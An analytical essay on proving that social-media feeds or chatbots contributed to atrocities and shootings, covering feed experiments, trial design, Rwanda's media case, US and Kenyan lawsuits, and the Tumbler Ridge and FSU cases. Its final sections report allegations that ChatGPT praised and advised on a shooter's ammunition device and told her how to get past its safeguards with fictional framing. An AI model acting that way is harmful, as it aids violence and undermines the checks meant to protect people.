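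Audits compare what two feeds show to the same person. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared ranked and chronological feeds from about 800 Twitter users in early 2023. Among political tweets, 46% of those the algorithm chose expressed hostility to another group, compared with 38% in the chronological feed. The difference is real but modest, and it may not apply to another platform, language or year.

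*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that assigned about 5,000 US users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on several issues in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not move them back, partly, it seems, because people kept following the new accounts the algorithm had led them to. So if a company turns off ranking in a crisis and nothing changes, the ranking may still have contributed to the violence earlier.

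These experiments measured attitudes or exposure, mostly among Americans in peacetime, and none measured killing. A two-point change in feelings is very weak evidence of whether someone would join a mob. The experiments also changed feeds for scattered individuals, while a massacre may depend on how many people in one town see the same rumour on the same evening.

### A trial prepared before a crisis

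A better test would change the ranking for whole districts and record violence there. Suppose observers fear attacks on a minority in a country with 120 districts, and a platform there plans to introduce a ranking that gives less weight to shares by strangers. The company could divide the districts into 12 groups of ten and switch one group every two weeks, in random order, so that all of them would have the new ranking within about six months. Each week, researchers would compare districts that had switched with those still waiting, because a national event, such as an assassination, would affect both.

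The company would save a copy of each version of the ranking and deposit the schedule and the analysis plan with an outside body before starting. For each district and day, it would record how many people saw posts that met a fixed definition of incitement, and how many saw them only because the algorithm had recommended them. It would also keep a random sample of everything the feed showed, in case the definition missed a local slur. A separate team would record attacks without knowing which districts had switched.

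In a case like Rwanda, comparing neighbouring districts will understate the medium's effect if violence spreads from one to the next. Researchers could put closely connected districts in the same group and leave out attacks near the borders between groups, but they would then have less data.

The hardest ethical question is whether the company may make some districts wait for a change that could save lives. The delay is easier to defend if the company could not safely introduce the change everywhere at once, or if nobody knows whether it will help. A change can help in one way and harm in another, as in the 2020 experiment, where the chronological feed reduced incivility but increased untrustworthy content. It would be wrong to give any district a feed that the researchers expected to be more dangerous than the existing one. An independent committee should also be able to end the trial and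 introduce the safer ranking everywhere if an attack looked imminent, even though this would destroy the comparison.

Consent is difficult because the people most at risk may not use the platform. In 2014 Facebook published an experiment that had altered the emotional tone of nearly 700,000 users' feeds, and many people objected that nobody had asked the users. Researchers should at least consult groups representing the minority beforehand and disclose that the trial exists, though perhaps not its schedule, which people planning attacks could exploit. The records are also sensitive, since an army could use them to find where its critics live. The outside body should keep the records abroad and hold only district totals where possible.

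Companies already change their rankings constantly, including in emergencies. Refusing to run a trial doesn't protect users from these changes, and it makes the effects harder to measure.

### How many attacks a trial would need

Violence is rare enough that a trial could easily miss an important effect. If half the observations come from each ranking and attacks occur independently, researchers would need data on about 2,800 attacks in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 250 for a 30% reduction and about 75 if the new ranking halved the number of attacks. In a country with 300 attacks a year, collecting enough data to detect the 10% reduction would take more than nine years.

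Real attacks come in clusters, because one rumour can set off violence in several villages. If this made the variance of the counts four times as large, the trial would need four times as many attacks. Adding users wouldn't help much, because the trial is short of attacks and districts. Researchers could instead count more common events, such as threats, vandalism and assaults, but they would have to assume that ranking affects massacres in a similar way. They could measure the effect of ranking on exposure much more precisely, because the platform shows millions of posts a day.

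### What the trial could show about one massacre

Suppose the trial finds that attacks are 25% more common under the old ranking, and a mob then kills 40 people in a district that still uses it. If the massacre is the same kind of event as the attacks in the trial, the probability of necessity is at least 1 − 1/1.25, or 20%. That would be good evidence that the old ranking was dangerous, but a court would need much more to conclude that it caused these 40 deaths. If soldiers had killed them under orders, as in much of Rakhine, the 20% might not apply.

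The exposure records could add more than the trial. If 6,000 people in the town saw a false rumour in the hours before the mob gathered, and 5,000 of them saw it only because the algorithm had recommended it, the case that the algorithm contributed would be much stronger, especially if members of the mob repeated the rumour. If only 15 people saw it, the feed probably mattered little, but investigators would still have to identify them, since one of them might have told everyone else, as the man on the shop roof did.

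## How courts have ruled on causation by feeds and chatbots

No court appears to have ordered a platform to hand over exposure records like these and then decided whether its feed contributed to a massacre, although a court could. Most lawsuits over feeds have failed on legal grounds other than causation before the company had to produce much evidence, and the lawsuits over chatbots are at an early stage. The most useful ruling is about the Rwandan radio station RTLM, which did not use an algorithm.

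### Which broadcasts contributed to killings in Rwanda

The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR), a UN court, tried three men in what became known as the media case. According to the ICTR's *Appeal Summary*, the case concerned the roles of Ferdinand Nahimana and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza in the radio station RTLM and of Hassan Ngeze in the newspaper *Kangura*. In December 2003 the trial judges convicted all three of genocide and other crimes. They reasoned that although someone else always carries out the killings to which media contribute, this does not reduce the media's causal role.

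The appeal judges did not reject that principle, but in November 2007 they overturned many of the convictions. JusticeInfo's *The Appeal Chamber Shows the Deficiencies and the Weaknesses* (2007) reports that they criticised both the prosecutor's case and the trial judges' legal analysis. Causation was part of the problem. The genocide began after someone shot down the president's plane on 6 April 1994, and the appeal judges treated broadcasts from before and after that date differently.

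After 6 April, RTLM named people and places, and killers attacked some of them soon afterwards. The appeal judges accepted that these broadcasts had substantially contributed to killings. They did not consider the link proven for earlier broadcasts, because the more time passes between a broadcast and a killing, the more likely it is that something else caused the killing. They also found too little evidence that *Kangura*, which had published its hateful articles before the genocide, had substantially contributed to it.

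The judges were applying the criminal standard of proof, so their ruling does not mean the earlier material had no effect. Years of propaganda may have done more to make the genocide possible than any single broadcast in April, but connecting that propaganda to a particular death is much harder.

Ngeze remained guilty of inciting genocide through *Kangura* even though the judges had rejected the causal link between the publication and violence. Incitement is a crime as soon as someone publishes the words, whether or not anybody acts on them, so a conviction for incitement is not evidence that a publication caused violence.

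Under the tribunal's test for aiding and abetting, the accused must have given practical help, encouragement or moral support that had a "substantial effect" on the crime. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the crime would not have happened otherwise, so someone who gives a killer a list of addresses can be guilty even if the killer could have found them elsewhere. But the accused must also have known that the act would assist the crime. If a feed recommended such a list to a mob, it could have a substantial effect without anyone at the company knowing, and then nobody there would be guilty of aiding and abetting.

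### American lawsuits over feeds

Most lawsuits over feeds are civil cases in the United States. The companies usually begin by asking the judge to dismiss the case. At that stage the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and considers whether they would be enough to win. Whether the judge dismisses the case or lets it continue, the ruling is therefore not a finding about whether the feed made a difference.

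| Attack | Why the claim failed | Did the court address causation? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Istanbul nightclub, 2017 | The companies had not knowingly helped with the attack | Partly, in deciding what counts as assistance | Supreme Court ruling, 2023 |
| Charleston church, 2015 | Immunity, and no plausible proximate cause | Yes, but only from the allegations | Over since October 2025 |
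| Buffalo supermarket, 2022 | Immunity and free speech | Only for a claim based on addiction alone | Before New York's highest court in July 2026 |
| Killings of Rohingya, 2017 | Time limit at first, then immunity on appeal | No | Appeal judges upheld the dismissal in April 2026 |

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in Istanbul sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a US anti-terrorism law. The family said the companies had let the group recruit and raise money on their platforms, and that the algorithms had recommended its posts. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It described the algorithms as matching any kind of content with users likely to want it, and saw no sign that the companies had knowingly and substantially assisted the attack. The family had not alleged that the gunman used any of the platforms or that the group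 planned the attack on them.

This ruling concerned culpable help rather than but-for causation. The court wrote that the weaker the connection between a company's help and an attack, the more a plaintiff must show that the help was intentional. A platform might greatly increase a terrorist group's recruitment and still win under this test if it treated the group like its other users.

The main issue in the other three cases was Section 230, a 1996 law that protects internet companies from liability as publishers of what their users post. Courts disagree about whether it covers recommendations. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled on the case of a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok showed her videos of a choking challenge. The court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, so the law did not protect them. Most other courts have treated choosing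 what to show a user as part of publishing, and therefore covered by the law.

The Charleston case is the only one of the four in which an appeals court directly held that the causal allegations were too weak. In June 2015 the white supremacist Dylann Roof murdered nine Black people at a church in South Carolina. The daughter of the Reverend Clementa Pinckney, one of the victims, sued Meta. According to the ABA Journal, she argued that Facebook's algorithms had used Roof's internet history to connect him with communities that made his views more extreme. MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Claims Against Meta Over South Carolina Mass Shooting* reports that the appeals court ruled two to one that Section 230 protected Meta. According to Meta's (2025) summary of the ruling for the Supreme Court, the appeals court also held that the complaint did not plausibly allege proximate causation, meaning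 a connection close enough to justify liability. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2025, as Curley (2025) reports in *Justices Won't Revive Church Shooting Claims Against Meta*.

The daughter's lawyers argued in their *MP v Meta Petition Reply* (2025) that immunity shields companies from discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, so nobody will learn how much the companies knew. They have a point, because a plaintiff must explain how a feed changed a killer to meet the causation requirement, but the best evidence of what it showed him is in the company's records. Without some such requirement, though, anyone could demand a company's records by pointing out that a murderer had an account.

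Some of the public evidence in the Charleston case also points away from Facebook. In a statement he posted online, Roof wrote that he had searched Google for crimes by Black people against white people, found a white supremacist group's website, and never been the same since. If that is true, a search engine's algorithm may have played a part in his radicalisation, though Facebook could still have reinforced his views later.

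In May 2022 a teenager who believed in the "great replacement" conspiracy theory murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and relatives sued many companies, including Meta, Google, Reddit and Discord. A trial judge let the suits continue in March 2024, but the New York Appellate Division reversed that decision in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). According to the law professor Goldman's *Social Media Services Aren’t Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting*, the vote was three to two, and the majority relied on both Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech.

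The plaintiffs tried to avoid Section 230 by arguing that the platforms were defective products designed to be addictive. The majority replied that the racist content was what had allegedly made the gunman violent, and that the companies were immune from liability for that content. A claim based on addiction alone would fail on causation, because one could not reasonably conclude that addictive features caused a mass murder regardless of what they showed him. Plaintiffs may therefore lose on immunity if they blame the content and on causation if they don't. The platforms' design and the racist posts probably worked together to cause the violence, but that claim is hard to bring under a law that protects companies from liability for the posts. The plaintiffs appealed, and the Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) describes a brief that the institute filed in New York's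 highest court in July 2026 on whether Section 230 covers recommendation algorithms.

Even if the plaintiffs win that appeal, they will have to separate the companies' contributions. The Buffalo gunman wrote that he started browsing the message board 4chan in May 2020 because he was bored. 4chan mostly orders discussions by their latest reply and does not choose posts for each user. If he picked up his beliefs there, ranked feeds on other sites may have added little. But a feed that had already interested him in such material might help explain why he went to 4chan.

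The Rohingya plaintiffs claimed more than the others. According to the Lemkin Institute, a genocide-prevention group, their complaint called Facebook's arrival in Myanmar "a substantial cause" of the genocide. Two refugees sued on behalf of a much larger group, but the trial judge dismissed the case because they had missed a two-year deadline, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, but relied on Section 230 instead. Neither court weighed evidence of what the feed had shown people in Rakhine or whether any of them had acted on it.

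### The murder of Meareg Amare

The case most likely to produce a ruling on the effect of a feed is in Kenya, where Section 230 does not apply. It concerns the 2020–22 war between Ethiopia's government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), an armed political movement. Meareg Amare, an ethnic Tigrayan, was a chemistry professor in Bahir Dar, a city outside Tigray. In the autumn of 2021, Facebook posts accused him of links to the TPLF.

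*Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes how users called Meareg a "snake". Some commenters complained that the posts would only warn him, and urged people to act quickly. On 3 November 2021, a group of men followed Meareg home from the university and shot him dead outside his house. According to allAfrica, his son Abrham had reported two posts that gave his father's location, and Facebook had not removed either before the killing.

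Abrham Meareg is now suing Meta together with Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. Fisseha, who worked for Amnesty International, says similar posts have made it unsafe for him to return to Ethiopia. Abrham alleges both that Facebook failed to remove the posts and that its algorithm promoted them, which are separate causal claims. Faster removal might have saved his father even if the algorithm had not spread the posts. But if thousands of people had already seen them by the time Abrham complained, removing them might have come too late, and the algorithm's role would matter more.

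The evidence for a causal link is stronger here than for most of the violence in Myanmar, because the posts named one man and he died within weeks. The posts resemble the RTLM broadcasts for which the Rwanda tribunal accepted a link. But the killers followed Meareg from work, so they may not have needed his address. allAfrica reports that they wore special forces uniforms. If they really belonged to a security force, that force might have had its own list of suspected TPLF supporters. The most useful evidence would show whether the killers, or whoever sent them, had seen the posts. Their phones or Facebook's viewing records might contain it.

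The dates also need checking. Gathimba writes that the first post against Meareg appeared three weeks before the murder, but allAfrica says his son reported posts a month before it. The difference affects how long Facebook had to respond. A court that had the posts and the complaint could easily settle the dates.

In April 2025 the High Court of Kenya rejected Meta's attempt to end the case (*Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC*, 2025). Meta had argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it isn't registered in Kenya, and that Facebook's terms of service send such disputes to American courts. Gathimba explains that the court relied on the fact that Facebook's posts were moderated from a centre in Nairobi when the plaintiffs sued in December 2022. According to Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025),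 the judge also refused to dismiss the claims on the basis of disputed facts, and sent the case to a panel of several judges because it raised new and complex questions.

The court decided only that it could hear the case, not that Meta had contributed to the murder. Amnesty International called the ruling a step towards holding technology companies accountable for "contributing to human rights abuses", which it may prove to be. The plaintiffs then asked to add new evidence, Meta objected, and the court scheduled a hearing on the dispute for 12 November 2026, five years after the murder. The judges had not yet considered whether the feed had played a part in it. If the case reaches trial, the court may struggle to get records from Meta, which is based in California.

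### Encouraging an attacker and failing to warn

Mass shootings by private individuals are atrocities only in the wider sense, but the lawsuits over them raise the same problem of causation. The plaintiffs claim that a chatbot encouraged the attacker or helped with the plan, or that the company knew enough to warn the police and did not. Either claim could be true without the other, since a chatbot could help a killer without anyone at the company noticing, and a company could fail to warn the police even if every reply its chatbot gave was harmless.

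The claims also need different comparisons. Claims of encouragement or assistance depend on what would have happened if the chatbot had refused or there had been no chatbot, while failure-to-warn claims depend on what would have happened if the company had called the police after the same conversation. The company's AI may have worked well in a failure-to-warn case, if software correctly flagged the danger and people then decided not to report it.

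In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured several others at Florida State University. A widow has sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A survivor filed a separate suit in August 2026 against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss one suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

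The case of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada, is more advanced. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, before shooting herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but she opened another.

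Victims' families, survivors, the local school district and the provincial government have filed 41 lawsuits, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). They claim that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the account considered Van Rootselaar a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports the province's allegation that the company's leaders rejected that recommendation. OpenAI has said it concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold for notifying police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

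### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI first argued that Canadian courts should hear the Tumbler Ridge cases. In a filing quoted in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026), the company said that the shooting involved British Columbia's police, mental health care, gun rules and schools. The same point could also support an argument about causation, since any of these might have prevented the attack.

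In November 2026 OpenAI added that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots, much as it protects books and video games. American courts have rejected most claims that a game or film caused a shooting. After a student killed three classmates in Kentucky in 1997, for instance, an appeals court held in 2002 that the makers of games and films he had enjoyed could not have foreseen his crime.

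Books do not have complete legal protection. In 1993 a hired killer murdered three people in Maryland after reading *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. He had followed many of its instructions, including how to make a silencer and how to alter the gun so police could not match it to the bullets. A federal appeals court let the victims' families sue the publisher, which later settled. For the sake of its legal argument, the publisher had conceded that it meant to help criminals and had helped this one, so the court did not have to decide causation. OpenAI has made no such concession. The case is still an example of good evidence of assistance, because coincidence could hardly explain so many matches between the instructions and the crime.

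Courts have also not resolved whether a chatbot's replies count as speech under the First Amendment. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to decide at an early stage that they do, in a case about a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed that decision.

OpenAI's third defence is that it had no duty to warn. People in the United States generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The plaintiffs rely on an exception from the 1970s, when California's Supreme Court held that psychotherapists may have to protect people their patients threaten. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argued that ChatGPT had played a similar role for Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replied that neither the company nor the chatbot is a licensed psychotherapist. As of early December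 2026, the judge had not ruled whether the cases could continue.

These defences are mostly about which court should hear the case, what the company owed to strangers and what speech the law protects. If OpenAI wins on any of them, the public may not learn whether ChatGPT affected what happened or whether a call to the police would have changed it.

### What a warning might have changed

To show that a warning would have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the plaintiffs have to establish what Canadian police would have done in response. Police said after the attack that officers had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there but later returned them. This history could support either side, because another warning might have added little to what the police already knew, or it might have persuaded them to take guns away permanently.

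Suppose, with invented numbers, that a call from OpenAI had a 60% chance of leading police to visit, that a visit had a 50% chance of leading them to remove guns or get her into treatment, and that doing so had a 50% chance of still preventing an attack eight months later. The call would then have had a 15% chance (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5) of saving the victims. A court that requires but-for causation to be more likely than not would reject the claim. But a 15% chance of saving eight people would have been an excellent reason to call, so the plaintiffs' losing on causation would not mean that the company had made the right decision.

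Police records could replace these guesses with better estimates. Investigators should look at what officers did after comparable reports from other technology companies, schools or relatives, and at how often they found and removed guns. They should also ask what OpenAI would have sent the police, because a transcript with a name and address would probably have led to a faster response than a general warning about an account.

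### What the conversation log leaves open

On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, with some redactions. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that most of them were to become public on 8 December, while those about weapons and explosives would stay sealed for now. OpenAI had invoked the Stored Communications Act, the law that kept Facebook's private messages from The Gambia, but the judge said OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT.

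She said "a central issue" in the cases was how ChatGPT responded to a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. It allegedly responded to her requests for violent sexualised fantasies. The log should show whether it did, but it cannot show what the user would have done if ChatGPT had refused.

An invented case shows why evidence beyond the chat log matters. A man writes in a paper diary on 3 March that he will attack a railway station on the morning of 1 May. On 20 March he asks a chatbot when the station is busiest, and it tells him that the evening rush is busier than the morning one. He changes the time in his diary and kills 12 people at six in the evening. The diary is strong evidence that he would have attacked without the chatbot, so the claim that the chatbot caused the attack looks weak. But the chatbot's answer may well have caused some of the deaths,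 since fewer people would have been there in the morning. An investigator who had only the chat log might have concluded that the plan began on 20 March.

He might have found the same information in the timetable. To test this, investigators could ask people with similar skills to find the answer without a chatbot, using only what was online at the time. If nearly all succeed within a few minutes, the chatbot probably made little difference. If most fail or give up, its answer was probably important. This test works well for facts about a station or a rifle, but not for encouragement.

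Changes in behaviour straight after a reply are often the best evidence of causation. CP24 summarises reporting by the magazine Mother Jones, based on unnamed sources, that Van Rootselaar had 3D-printed an ammunition device and that ChatGPT called it "super cute" and later advised her on how to make it work better. The praise came after she had made the device, so it cannot explain why she made it. The advice might have affected the attack if she then changed the device and used it at the school, and if the original version would have worked less well. Her printer files, which may have dates, and the device itself would be better evidence of this than the chat log.

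According to the same reporting, ChatGPT told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. The chat log may be enough to establish whether this advice helped her get answers. If ChatGPT refused a question, later suggested the fictional framing, and then answered the same question in that form, the advice almost certainly helped. Replaying the conversation without the advice would not add much, because she might have thought of the framing herself. Whether the answer affected the attack is a separate question.

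To test whether a chatbot's encouragement contributed to an attack, investigators could compare its replies with dated signs of preparation, such as purchases, target practice or messages to friends. If someone had dropped a plan for months and took it up again an hour after the chatbot praised it, the reply probably mattered. A gradual increase in both preparation and violent replies proves little, because a person who is getting closer to an attack may ask more violent questions, and so receive more violent replies, even if the replies have no effect. Investigators could also check what the person did after the chatbot refused or suggested getting help. If the person usually stopped preparing for a few days, the replies probably influenced them, though they might already have been calmer on those days and so asked questions that led to gentler replies.

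Comparing attackers with other users is of limited help. A chatbot's replies may have been dangerous even if many people had similar conversations without hurting anyone, because a reply might be dangerous only when the user already has a gun and a grievance. Mass shootings are also too rare for a company to measure how changing its chatbot affects them, even with hundreds of millions of users.

Investigators should also check that the log is complete. Van Rootselaar had at least two accounts, and an attacker may also use other chatbots, search engines and forums, or talk to friends who already approve. She is dead, so she can't explain which of these influenced her. The Florida State gunman survived, so investigators can ask him, but a defendant facing a murder charge has a reason to blame the chatbot. His account would be more convincing if he had told someone before the shooting that the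 chatbot was influencing him.
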